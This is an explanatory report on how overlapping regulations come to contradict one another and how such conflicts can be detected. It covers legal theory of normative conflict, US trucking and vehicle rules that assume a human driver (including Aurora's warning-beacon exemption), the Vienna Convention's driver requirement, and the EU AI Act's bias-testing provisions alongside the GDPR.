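# How layered AI regulations come to contradict one another, and how to detect it

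## Four ways two laws can fail to fit, and how courts choose between them

Most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of new rules that legislatures and agencies have added to older law. A company that sells software for screening job applicants has to follow the AI law that applies where it does business, as well as older privacy, employment and discrimination law. Different people wrote these layers at different times, and many who wrote the older ones did not have such software in mind, so the layers do not always fit. Legal theorists call a clash between two rules a normative conflict, or an antinomy, and have argued since the nineteenth century about which rule should prevail. Examples involving AI and automation come from the traffic and vehicle rules that now have to cover automated cars, from the European Union's AI Act alongside its data protection regulation (the GDPR)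 and product safety law, and from the AI statutes of individual US states.

### Contradiction, divergence, overlap and gap

People call rules "conflicting" in at least four situations. Two laws *contradict* each other when one person cannot comply with both, or when they give the same facts different legal results. For example, one law may require a clinic to delete a patient's scan after thirty days while another requires the clinic to keep it for a year. Two laws *diverge* when they set different thresholds or definitions but meeting the stricter one satisfies both, as when one law requires a company to report a software failure within 72 hours and another requires a report within 24. They *overlap* when they separately impose the same or nearly the same duty, as when two agencies each require a written risk assessment of the same machine on their own forms. They leave a *gap* when each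 leaves a matter to the other and neither covers it. For example, if a medical device statute excludes software and a software statute excludes medical products, neither covers a diagnostic app.

Only the clinic faces a logical conflict. Azevedo's *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts* gives the usual two conditions for a conflict: both rules must apply to the same case, and their effects must be incompatible. In a gap, no rule applies. In divergence and overlap, both rules apply, but one course of action can satisfy both.

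The milder misfits still cost money and take effort, and lawmakers try to prevent them. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, local regulations should not in principle repeat the provisions of a superior law. *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation* (2012) points out that lawyers also remove duplicates by treating the more specific rule as the only one that applies.

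The line between divergence and contradiction is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* (Yip, 2024) discusses a stock example in which one treaty provides forty years of copyright protection and another provides fifty. If forty years is a minimum, a country that grants fifty satisfies both treaties. If the shorter treaty also entitles the public to copy freely from year forty-one, no country can satisfy both. Anyone comparing the treaties therefore has to find out whether each number is a minimum, a maximum or an exact term.

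### The logical forms of a contradiction

In the simplest kind of conflict, one law requires what another prohibits. *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict* (Hill, 1987) gives the example of two orders, "Smith, open the door" and "Smith, do not open the door". Smith cannot obey both. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, writes these orders as O(A) and O(not-A), where A is Smith opening the door and O means "it is obligatory that". Hill reports that most philosophers recognized a conflict only where one person could not comply with both norms.

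A duty can also clash with a permission not to act. Suppose one law requires a landlord to put a camera in the lobby and another allows the landlord to refuse. Installing the camera complies with both laws, so the joint-compliance test finds no conflict. But a permission not to do A amounts to the denial of O(A), so the laws contradict each other on whether the landlord has a duty to install the camera. *Identification of Contradictions in Regulation*, by Araszkiewicz, Francesconi and Zurek, gives a similar example in which one rule forbids vehicles in a park and another admits ambulances.

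The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the joint-compliance test too narrow for such cases. He replaced obedience with "conformity", which includes using a permission, so nobody can conform both to a rule that permits an act and to one that prohibits it. Hill objected that on this account the conflict exists only if somebody chooses to use the permission, and proposed a wider test, under which two norms conflict when one interferes with the intended working of the other. By that test, a tax credit for saving energy conflicts with a deregulation of natural gas that leads people to burn more of it. That seems too wide for anyone who has to comply with rules, since a household can claim the credit and buy the gas without breaking any law. By contrast, somebody who relies on a permission that another law takes away can be fined.

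Rules that set consequences rather than require or forbid conduct, such as tax rates and penalties, can also conflict. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency in the Internal Revenue Code* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines a case that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky found in US tax law. A man has lived in his own house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and a year later he sells the house because her place of work has changed. The statute exempts part of the couple's gain from tax, up to a reduced limit. That limit is calculated from one of two other limits, "whichever is applicable", but the statute doesn't specify which one applies to a couple like this. On one reading the limit is $500,000, and on the other it is $375,000. A regulation later resolved this by adding up each spouse's separate limit.

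Yip doubts that anyone can identify conflicts from the text in this way. International law prohibits a state from invading another, but it also requires an occupying army, even an unlawful one, to maintain public order, which may take force. Hardly any lawyer treats this duty and this prohibition as conflicting, because the two bodies of rules have compatible aims, and an aggressor who lets the occupied territory fall into chaos has broken both. The example is imperfect, since the aggressor could satisfy both rules by leaving, but it shows that a program that only matches "must" against "must not" will flag pairs that lawyers would not call conflicts.

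### Conflicts that appear only for some facts

Many pairs of rules look compatible until a particular case brings them into conflict. In *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, Svan Relac gives the example of a ban on stopping in front of military bases and a duty to stop at red lights. Drivers can obey both rules unless they reach a red light in front of a base.

Azevedo, following the Danish philosopher Alf Ross, sorts such cases by how far the rules' conditions overlap. If two incompatible rules have the same conditions, they conflict whenever either applies. If one rule covers a special case of the other, as with ambulances and vehicles, they conflict whenever the special rule applies. If each rule has conditions that the other lacks, as with the traffic light and the base, they conflict only when the facts happen to meet the conditions of both.

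Azevedo argues, contrary to some theorists, that conflicts of this last sort can exist before any concrete case arises. Suppose citizens must pay taxes under one rule, and the unemployed need not under another. The first rule implies that an unemployed citizen must pay, and the second implies that the same person need not, so the conflict is visible from the rules alone. In principle, then, a checker can search for combinations of conditions under which two rules conflict, though finding such a combination doesn't show that it will ever occur.

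Different terms can hide the fact that two laws cover the same subject. Araszkiewicz and colleagues describe a 1985 European directive that required an environmental assessment of urban projects before the authorities granted planning permission. British rules allowed the assessment only at the first stage, "outline planning permission", and not later, when the authority approved the details it had held back. Only a reader who knows that outline permission is a narrower kind of planning permission will see the breach.

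### Which law wins

Courts and lawyers have three traditional rules for choosing between conflicting laws. A higher law prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), so a constitution overrides a statute and a statute overrides a ministry's regulation. A later law prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific law prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*). China's Legislation Law codifies all three.

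The preference for the later law and the preference for the specific law can conflict. An old US statute gave Native Americans priority for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and in 1972 Congress passed a general ban on discrimination in federal employment. Preferring the later law would end the priority, while preferring the specific law would preserve it. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the priority, reasoning that the two statutes dealt with different problems and could coexist. In *Radzanower v. Touche Ross* (1976), a dispute over where plaintiffs may sue a national bank, the Court repeated the principle behind that result, that a specific statute holds "regardless of the priority of enactment" unless there is a clear intention to the contrary.

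In China, when a new general provision conflicts with an older special provision in another law and nobody can determine which applies, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a set of draft conclusions by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on international law, says the choice between the later rule and the more specific one depends on context. It adds that the date matters most between treaties with similar aims, and that a later treaty does not automatically take priority over an earlier one in a different field of law.

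Logic does not determine which norm should prevail either. In 1914, early in his career, the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen argued that the later norm takes priority as a purely logical consequence of the unity of a legal system. But as Relac explains, the law of non-contradiction requires at most that one norm give way, and a rule that the *earlier* norm always wins would remove the contradiction just as well.

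### Consistent reading, savings clauses and preemption

Courts usually try to reconcile two laws before choosing between them. The International Law Commission calls this the principle of harmonization, under which lawyers should, as far as possible, read several norms that bear on one issue as a single set of compatible obligations. The law firm Slaughter and May's post *Interaction of EU digital laws and regulators* describes a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to EU acts of equal rank that establish no priority between them.

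Legislators can also address the relationship in the text with a savings clause, which provides that a law leaves another law unaffected, often with the words "without prejudice to". The clause does not help somebody who cannot obey both laws, and it may not even settle which one prevails. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, applies "without prejudice" to a list of other instruments, but Bania (2023), in *Fitting the digital markets act in the existing legal framework*, argues that the Act may still override some of them because it is the more specific law.

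In the United States, the Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into express preemption, where a clause in a federal statute displaces state law, and implied preemption, which courts infer from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts infer it where federal regulation fills a whole field, where state law obstructs the purposes of Congress, or where nobody can comply with both laws. The Supreme Court illustrated this last case with a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. A grocer could comply with both by selling no avocados, but the Court rejected that kind of argument in a case about drug labels, because it would make impossibility "all but meaningless".

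Federal law can preempt state law even when the two don't contradict each other. Federal law on slaughterhouses displaces state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" its own, and the Court applied that clause against California although slaughterhouses could comply with both sets of rules. Savings clauses give limited protection here too. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which is judge-made law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court still held that federal law displaced a claim that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag.

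Courts apply all these rules after the event. A company deciding whether to delete a file cannot ask a court in advance which law will prevail, and even a careful guess may be wrong. A state with conflicting treaties can be in a worse position. The International Law Commission concludes that if a state has made incompatible promises to different partners, it owes both and is responsible for whichever it breaks. In *United States v. Colon-Ortiz*, a federal drug statute contained two "directly contradictory" penalty schemes. The court treated the lack of warning as a defect in its own right, and held that evidence of what Congress had meant could not cure it, because people are entitled to learn the penalties from the statute's own words.

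### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Anyone who wants to know beforehand has to go looking for conflicts, and a checker, whether a lawyer or a program, can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a real conflict, or it can raise a false alarm over rules that fit together. *Precision* is the share of flagged conflicts that are real. *Recall* is the share of real conflicts that the checker flags. Suppose a checker compares ten pairs of invented rules:

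| Pair | Law A | Law B | Contradiction? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete logs after 30 days | Keep logs for a year | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Report failures within 24 hours | Report failures within 72 hours | No, divergence | Yes |
| 3 | Publish the test results | Keep the test results secret | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Assess risks every year | Assess risks every year | No, overlap | No |
| 5 | Staff must work overtime on request | Staff may refuse overtime | Yes | No |
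| 6 | Train all staff | Appoint a safety officer | No | No |
| 7 | Encrypt stored data | Show stored data to inspectors | No | Yes |
| 8 | The fine for late filing is €1,000 | The fine for late filing is €5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Label the product in French | Label the product in English | No | No |
| 10 | Obtain consent before recording | Store recordings within the country | No | No |

The checker flags five pairs, and three of them are contradictions, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. The table holds four contradictions, so the checker's recall is 3/4, or 75%. Both figures depend on what counts as a conflict. If divergences count too, pair 2 becomes a correct flag, and precision and recall both rise to 80%.

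A test on ten pairs, four of them contradictory, also makes a checker look better than it would on full laws. Two laws with a hundred rules each make 10,000 pairs. Suppose ten of those are contradictions, and the checker finds nine of them but wrongly flags one in every hundred of the rest. It then produces about 109 flags, of which nine are real, so its recall is 90% and its precision is about 8%. Recall is harder to measure than precision, because precision only requires reviewing the flags, while recall requires knowing every real conflict between the two laws, including those the checker missed.

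## Driving rules that assume a human driver

Traffic and vehicle law places many duties on "the driver", and for most of its history there was no need to specify that the driver was a person inside the vehicle. Searching the older rules and the newer automated-vehicle laws for cases where one requires what the other forbids would reveal few conflicts, because most arise from unstated assumptions in the older rules.

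### A truck that cannot put out its own triangles

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies. Its rule in section 392.22(b) of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a driver who stops a truck on a highway or its shoulder, other than for traffic, to switch on the hazard flashers and set out warning devices within ten minutes. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) gives the distances. One device goes about 10 feet from the truck on the side where traffic passes, another about 100 feet behind it, and a third about 100 feet in front. If a curve or the crest of a hill lies within 500 feet, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet from the truck in that direction.

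Two neighbouring provisions, summarized in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), rule out the obvious substitute, a flashing light on the truck itself. Section 393.95(f) accepts three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (a kind of flare), and allows other devices only in addition to these. Section 393.25(e) requires exterior lamps to burn steadily, with a few exceptions.

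Aurora Operations builds Level 4 driving systems for long-haul trucks. A Level 4 system drives by itself within a defined set of roads and conditions and needs no human to take over there. If such a truck breaks down with nobody aboard, there is no one to place a warning triangle 100 feet up the road.

Texas, where Aurora tested its beacons, has allowed automated vehicles to run without a human inside since 2017, and the federal rule does not forbid that. A company can comply with both laws by keeping a person aboard or in a second vehicle close behind. Aurora's Ossa Fisher wrote in *Standing Up for Safety* (2025) that the rule would not stop the company from lawfully launching driverless trucks. In the terms used here, the two laws therefore diverge, because Texas does not require anyone to be present, the federal rule in effect requires somebody within ten minutes' reach, and meeting the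 stricter rule satisfies both. But meeting it costs about as much as the driver the truck was supposed to do without, much as the grocer in the avocado case could obey both laws only by giving up avocados.

Read literally, the rule instead leaves a gap. It binds "the driver", so if the truck has no driver, nobody owes the duty. The companies didn't rely on that reading and asked FMCSA for an exemption.

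### The request of 2023 and its denial

Waymo and Aurora asked for an exemption to use amber lights that flash forward and backward from high on the cab. They wanted it to cover "similarly situated companies" and allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA published the request in March 2023 and received 51 comments, of which 25 supported it, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Waymo left trucking that July, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*.

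FMCSA may grant an exemption only if it would probably keep the roads at least as safe as the rule does, so the companies needed evidence that beacons work as well as triangles. FMCSA's decision notice, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), describes the two studies the companies submitted. In one, which Waymo sponsored, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive on a closed track, half by day and half at night, and come upon a truck stopped on the shoulder, in their lane and just after a curve. The report concluded that the participants preferred the beacons. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. Similar shares of drivers reacted to beacons and to triangles, at similar distances.

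The agency denied the request in December 2024, partly because it was so broad that it would have exempted unknown companies using unspecified lights. The agency also read the studies less favourably than the companies had. In Aurora's study, beacons drew 2.75% more reactions than triangles overall, but fewer in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. The beacons had flashed for only about 64 minutes in total. On the track, nine of twelve daytime drivers noticed and recognized the truck with beacons after the curve, compared with twelve of twelve with triangles. When asked which device better signals a stopped truck, eight in ten of those who answered chose triangles. In both studies, a person rather than an automated system had apparently switched on the lights.

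FMCSA called the beacons' result at the curve "significantly" worse, which overstates the evidence from 24 drivers. If the three misses had been distributed among the drivers at random, all three would have been in the beacon group about one time in nine. A more serious weakness is that neither study measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody can tell whether they were responding to the beacons, the triangles or just a large truck at the roadside.

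The rule also lacks evidence. Fisher wrote that no research shows that triangles improve safety, that the requirement dates from 1972, and that the agency announced a first study of their benefits only in January 2025. The companies therefore had to prove that their beacons were equivalent to a device whose effect nobody had measured. Beacons can easily match triangles if triangles do little, but a light fixed to the cab would probably be a poor replacement if triangles matter most on blind curves, as the rule implies.

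Truck drivers' main argument was about distance. Driver Michael Eaton wrote in a comment quoted by Land Line that the point of a triangle is "advance warning distance". At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 95 feet a second, so a triangle 100 feet behind a trailer gives roughly one extra second of warning, and one placed 500 feet back, before a curve, gives about five. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles and publishes Land Line, said that triangles keep working when a truck's electrical system fails. The transit workers' union asked how beacons would perform on a truck lying on its side. Greg Regan, who led a federation of transport unions, accused the companies of trying to cut jobs, FreightWaves reported.

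Supporters replied that placing triangles is dangerous because a person must walk into or beside moving traffic, sometimes at night and in bad weather. FMCSA agreed that sparing drivers this walk was promising. But the exemption covered trucks without drivers, so this benefit could not support granting it.

### From waivers to a five-year exemption

Aurora sued in January 2025, and Land Line quotes its complaint that the denial "stifles innovation". Reason (2026) reports that the company settled with the Trump administration in October 2025, and the settlement let it use cab-mounted beacons under a limited waiver as long as it collected safety data. A waiver is more limited than an exemption. Congress restricted waivers to three months and to "unique events", and FMCSA can issue one without asking for public comment. The first ran from October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026. FMCSA (2026) granted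 another from April 10 to July 9, and FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) covered July 10 to October 9. Issuing waivers back to back stretches the meaning of "unique events".

In April 2026 FMCSA published Aurora's application for a five-year exemption, which would be open to any company that runs Level 4 trucks and notifies the agency in writing. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks and expected to have more than 200 Level 4 trucks by the end of the year and perhaps thousands within five years. It resubmitted the two studies from 2022 and added its record under the first waiver, when 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles. The beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total, and Aurora knew of no malfunctions, and no collisions while a truck was stopped with its beacons on.

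Ten hours without a crash is weak evidence of safety. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it rules out only crash rates above about one per three hours of stopping, which is far higher than anyone fears. But the figures do show how burdensome the old rule is, since people would have had to ride along for half a million miles to be present for those ten hours of stops.

OOIDA opposed the application, and Land Line counted 364 comments, many from truck drivers who objected. FMCSA granted it anyway. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, reports that the exemption runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. The beacons must flash from designated points on the cab at a set brightness, have redundant power sources and turn on within five minutes of a stop. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and companies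 must report certain crashes within five days.

These conditions address many of the problems the agency found in 2024. The devices now have a specification, the power supply has a backup, and each truck may use the exemption only on roads and in conditions for which its operator has validated it. Curves remain the weak point, because none of the conditions Cruz lists puts a warning farther up the road than the cab. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes the industry's response as split.

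The exemption also creates a new difference between exempt and conventional trucks. FMCSA justified it partly on the grounds that nobody has to walk into traffic, but drivers of conventional trucks must still do so. Aurora had suggested extending the permission to human drivers, and two commenters had asked for the same in 2023, but the exemption does not cover them. No state can correct this difference or undo the exemption for the exempt trucks, because federal law bars states from enforcing rules that conflict with an exemption.

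In one paragraph of its April 2026 notice, FMCSA swapped two section numbers, citing 393.95(f) as the steady-lamp rule and 393.25(e) as the list of warning devices. The waiver letter and an earlier paragraph of the same notice cite both correctly. A program that checked the rules by following the swapped references would compare the beacons with the wrong rules.

### Pedals, mirrors and the driver's seat

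Standards for building vehicles also assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers may not sell a new vehicle that fails them. Standard 135, on the brakes of cars and light trucks, requires a foot control for the main brakes, and Standard 111 requires mirrors and a rear-view image for a driver, though no standard outright requires a steering wheel.

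In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car it had designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In February 2016 the agency agreed to treat the self-driving system as the "driver", which solved the problem for some provisions. But NHTSA could not read "foot control" to cover a system without feet, and told Google it would need an exemption or a change in the standard. Redefining "driver" helps with rules that depend only on who the driver is, but not with rules that describe a human body doing something.

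No state law requires a car without pedals, and the 2017 Texas law allows automated vehicles only if they meet the federal standards. The state and federal rules therefore differ without contradicting each other, and a manufacturer can satisfy both by leaving in pedals that nobody uses. Waymo did this for years, running its taxi service with ordinary cars that kept their controls.

The crash standards instead left a gap for cars with no steering wheel. They set separate protection requirements for the driver and the front passenger, and identified the driver's seat by the steering wheel, so it was unclear what protection the left front seat needed in a car without one. In 2022, NHTSA rewrote the standards so that a front seat without driving controls gets the protection required for a passenger seat. It also exempted goods-only vehicles from rules that protect occupants.

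Until NHTSA rewrites the remaining standards, manufacturers need exemptions. A company can get one to field-test a new safety feature, for example, but it lasts at most two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020 to Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle had no seats and so did not need mirrors. The cap of 2,500 is large enough for a trial but far too low for a manufacturer that wants to sell cars without pedals to the public.

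NHTSA has since streamlined its exemption programmes and announced that it will revise the standards on controls and displays, lighting, mirrors, stability control, and sun visors and warning labels. It says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once this work is complete. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the agency's package in the summer of 2026 was also meant to prepare a national framework. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes an October proposal that would drop unnecessary manual controls and let automated trucks show blue-green lights when they drive without human oversight.

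### Who is the driver, and who gets the ticket

State traffic codes need somebody to hold responsible when a vehicle runs a red light. Three states with many automated vehicles have chosen differently.

Under Texas's 2017 law, the owner of the automated driving system "is considered the operator" while the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. A ticket therefore goes to a company. This rule applies only to judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it does not decide who is liable to a person the vehicle injures.

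Under wording Florida adopted in 2019, the automated driving system itself "shall be deemed to be the operator". The state's earlier law had named the person who engaged the system. The change makes clear that a car with nobody inside can be lawful. But software has no money and no licence to lose, and the sentence that makes it the operator does not specify who pays instead. A court or another provision might fill this gap by turning to the vehicle's owner.

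California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". This works well for a test car with an engineer at the wheel, but the operator of a driverless taxi could be an employee at the company's control centre, the company, or conceivably the passenger who taps "start" on a screen. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and let it go without a ticket because there was no driver to cite.

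California added a rule but left its definition of "operator" unchanged. A 2024 law lets the police send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from July 2026. The manufacturer could lose more than the price of a ticket, since it needs a state permit to put its vehicles on the road. Covington (2026) reports that the permit requirements in the state's new regulations include a "safety case", which explains the vehicle's operation with supporting evidence, and proof that the company can pay damages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced these regulations in April. They also allow heavy automated trucks in the state for the first time. The Vehicle Code now has both an "operator", who may be an individual, and a manufacturer that receives the notice.

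On a drive from Texas to Florida, a truck's legal operator changes from a company to a piece of software, though the truck is the same. This is at most a divergence, not a contradiction, because each state's definition governs only its own roads and the company never has to satisfy two of them on the same stretch of highway. But the company does have to know who is responsible for a violation in each state.

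Federal trucking rules add another definition, under which a driver is "any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle". Software is not a person, so a truck in Florida can have an operator under state law but no driver under federal law. The US Department of Transportation said in 2018 that it would adapt "driver" and "operator" to include automated systems. If it did so for the triangle rule, the software would be required to set out warning triangles, which it cannot physically do.

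### A treaty that requires a driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty, commits its members to common traffic rules so that they can admit one another's vehicles and drivers. The United States is not a party, but most European countries are. Article 8 provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver" and that the driver must be able to control it at all times.

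The treaty required a driver in every vehicle, so a national law that let vehicles run without one was in true contradiction with it. The conflict has the same form as a duty to install a camera and a permission to refuse. A government that used its law's permission to run driverless vehicles would have broken its promise to the other treaty members.

The members repaired this in two steps. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted systems that help with driving if they meet international technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off, but it still presupposed a driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, deems the requirement of a driver "satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how such vehicles operate.

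The treaty thus keeps its requirement for a driver but treats it as met, and only within the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets. A German approval of a driverless shuttle does not oblige France to accept the shuttle on its roads, so for these vehicles the treaty no longer does what its members created it to do. Article 34 bis also leaves the driver's other tasks unchanged. For example, the Convention has its own version of the triangle rule, which in some circumstances requires a warning device to be placed at a suitable distance from a vehicle standing on the road outside a town. A driver who is only deemed to exist cannot place the device.

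### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Speed | Scope | What it leaves inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Fast, with no public comment | Aurora and others that notify FMCSA, for three months at a time | The rule's text, which applies again when the waiver lapses |
| Exemption from trucking rules | 21 months from publication to a denial; six months to a grant | Level 4 trucks whose operators notify FMCSA, until October 2031 | Trucks with human drivers still need triangles |
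| Exemption from vehicle standards | Case by case | Typically up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, for two years | Every vehicle above the cap |
| New definition of "driver" | As fast as one statute or one agency letter | Every rule that uses the word | Duties that need hands, feet or eyes; different choices by different states |
| Rewritten rule | Years | Everybody the rule covers | Other rules that still assume a driver |

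The quick fixes are narrow, and they leave in place rule text that doesn't fit driverless trucks. Someone reading only section 392.22(b) would conclude that Aurora's trucks break the law every time they stop on a shoulder. To find out otherwise, a person or a program has to know about a separate Federal Register notice, check that the company has notified the agency, and check the date.

A new definition has the opposite fault. It reaches every rule that uses the word, including rules written with a human body in mind. For example, FMCSA limits drivers' working hours because people get tired. If the software is the driver, the limit makes no sense for it, and if there is no driver, the limit applies to nobody. Either result may be harmless for the software, but it is then unclear whether any hours limit covers a person who supervises several trucks from an office and can also get tired.

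Only rewriting the rules can settle such questions one at a time, and that takes longest. FMCSA asked for public comments on adapting its rules to automated trucks in 2019, and its December 2024 denial said a rulemaking was under way. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the agency was still developing the proposed rules in September 2026, when the Department of Transportation published its automated vehicle strategy through 2030. The open questions include drivers' qualifications, hours of service and roadside inspections. In November 2025, another technology company asked for a permanent change to the triangle rule alone, to allow other warning systems (Land Line, *The regulation blocking driverless trucks*, 2025). If FMCSA neither renews the exemption nor changes the rule by October 2031, the old duty will apply again, perhaps to thousands of trucks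 with nobody aboard.

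## The EU AI Act and the GDPR

Nobody writing the triangle rule in 1972 could have had driverless trucks in mind, but the drafters of the European Union's AI Act knew that an older law already covered much of their subject, and they referred to it throughout. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation in the EU that handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It requires a legal basis for each use of the data, limits how long anyone may keep it, and entitles people to see, correct and erase what others hold about them.

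The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems more like products and sorts them by risk. It bans a few practices and attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's online introduction to the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can prevent somebody from getting a loan. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, traces the friction between the two laws to the AI Act being a product safety law while the GDPR protects a fundamental right.

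Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, a savings clause, EU data protection law applies to any personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR except where Article 4a or Article 59 applies. Article 4a concerns bias. Article 59 lets developers in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments under an authority's supervision, reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Outside these exceptions, a company cannot use the AI Act to justify a breach of the GDPR. The clause took this form in July 2026, when the AI Omnibus amended the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the original clause named Article 10(5) instead of Article 4a.

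### Testing for bias without the data that reveal it

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Suppose a provider tests a CV-sorting program on 1,000 equally qualified past applicants, and the program recommends 370 of them for interview. If the provider knows each applicant's ethnicity, it may find that the program recommended 320 of the 800 applicants from the majority (40%) but only 50 of the 200 from a minority (25%). Without ethnicity data, the provider can't see this difference. Removing ethnicity from the program's inputs doesn't prevent the bias, because surnames, schools and postcodes carry much of the same information.

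Article 9 of the GDPR forbids anyone to process special category data, which include data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Authorities can interpret the list broadly. Europrivacy (2026), a website that republishes regulators' news, reports that Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million in October 2026. The case concerned users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, and the authority treated use of the app alone as data on sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so Article 9 does not stop a provider from comparing men with women.

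Two of the exceptions might help the provider. One is explicit consent, but job applicants may not feel free to refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't, which would skew the test results. The other is substantial public interest, but the provider can rely on it only on the basis of EU or national law.

Without such a law, a provider that could find ethnic bias only by using ethnicity data would have to look for it under one regulation and could not lawfully do so under the other. That would be a true contradiction. The drafters dealt with it in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" to process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026) notes that Recital 70, in the Act's preamble, connects this permission to the GDPR's public interest exception. Article 4a keeps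 the permission and its six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit any reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. Nobody transmits or transfers the data to other parties or otherwise gives them access.
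5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition is hard to apply because data that a company calls anonymous may not be. In September 2026 the Italian authority fined IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over a database of health information on about a million patients. IQVIA had treated the data as anonymous, but the authority found that someone could single out patients by combining their permanent identifiers with details such as year of birth, diagnoses and location. A provider that makes the same mistake in a bias test would be processing special category data without meeting any of the other conditions.

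### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The old permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. It did not cover the maker of a system outside the high-risk list, or a hospital that had bought a diagnostic program and wanted to know whether it worked equally well for all ethnic groups. This was not quite a contradiction, because Article 10 did not require either of them to test for bias. Discrimination law forbade them to treat patients or customers worse because of ethnicity, but they could obey both laws by not using the software.

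Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use it only if they meet the same six conditions and the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The article specifies that they have no duty to test.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, criticised the draft of this article in a joint opinion in January 2026. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, describes them as supporting the aim of making the AI Act easier to implement but objecting to specific simplifications that could weaken fundamental rights.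 The Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary". The two authorities wanted to keep the original Act's stricter standard and limit the wider permission to cases where bias could do serious harm.

The final text restores "strictly necessary" and names the harms that count, which addresses much of this criticism. But a company still decides for itself, before any authority reviews the question, whether synthetic data would be enough. At a 2026 IAPP conference, Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, said of the new rule that "the balance isn't quite right yet" (Roccia, 2026, *A view from Brussels*).

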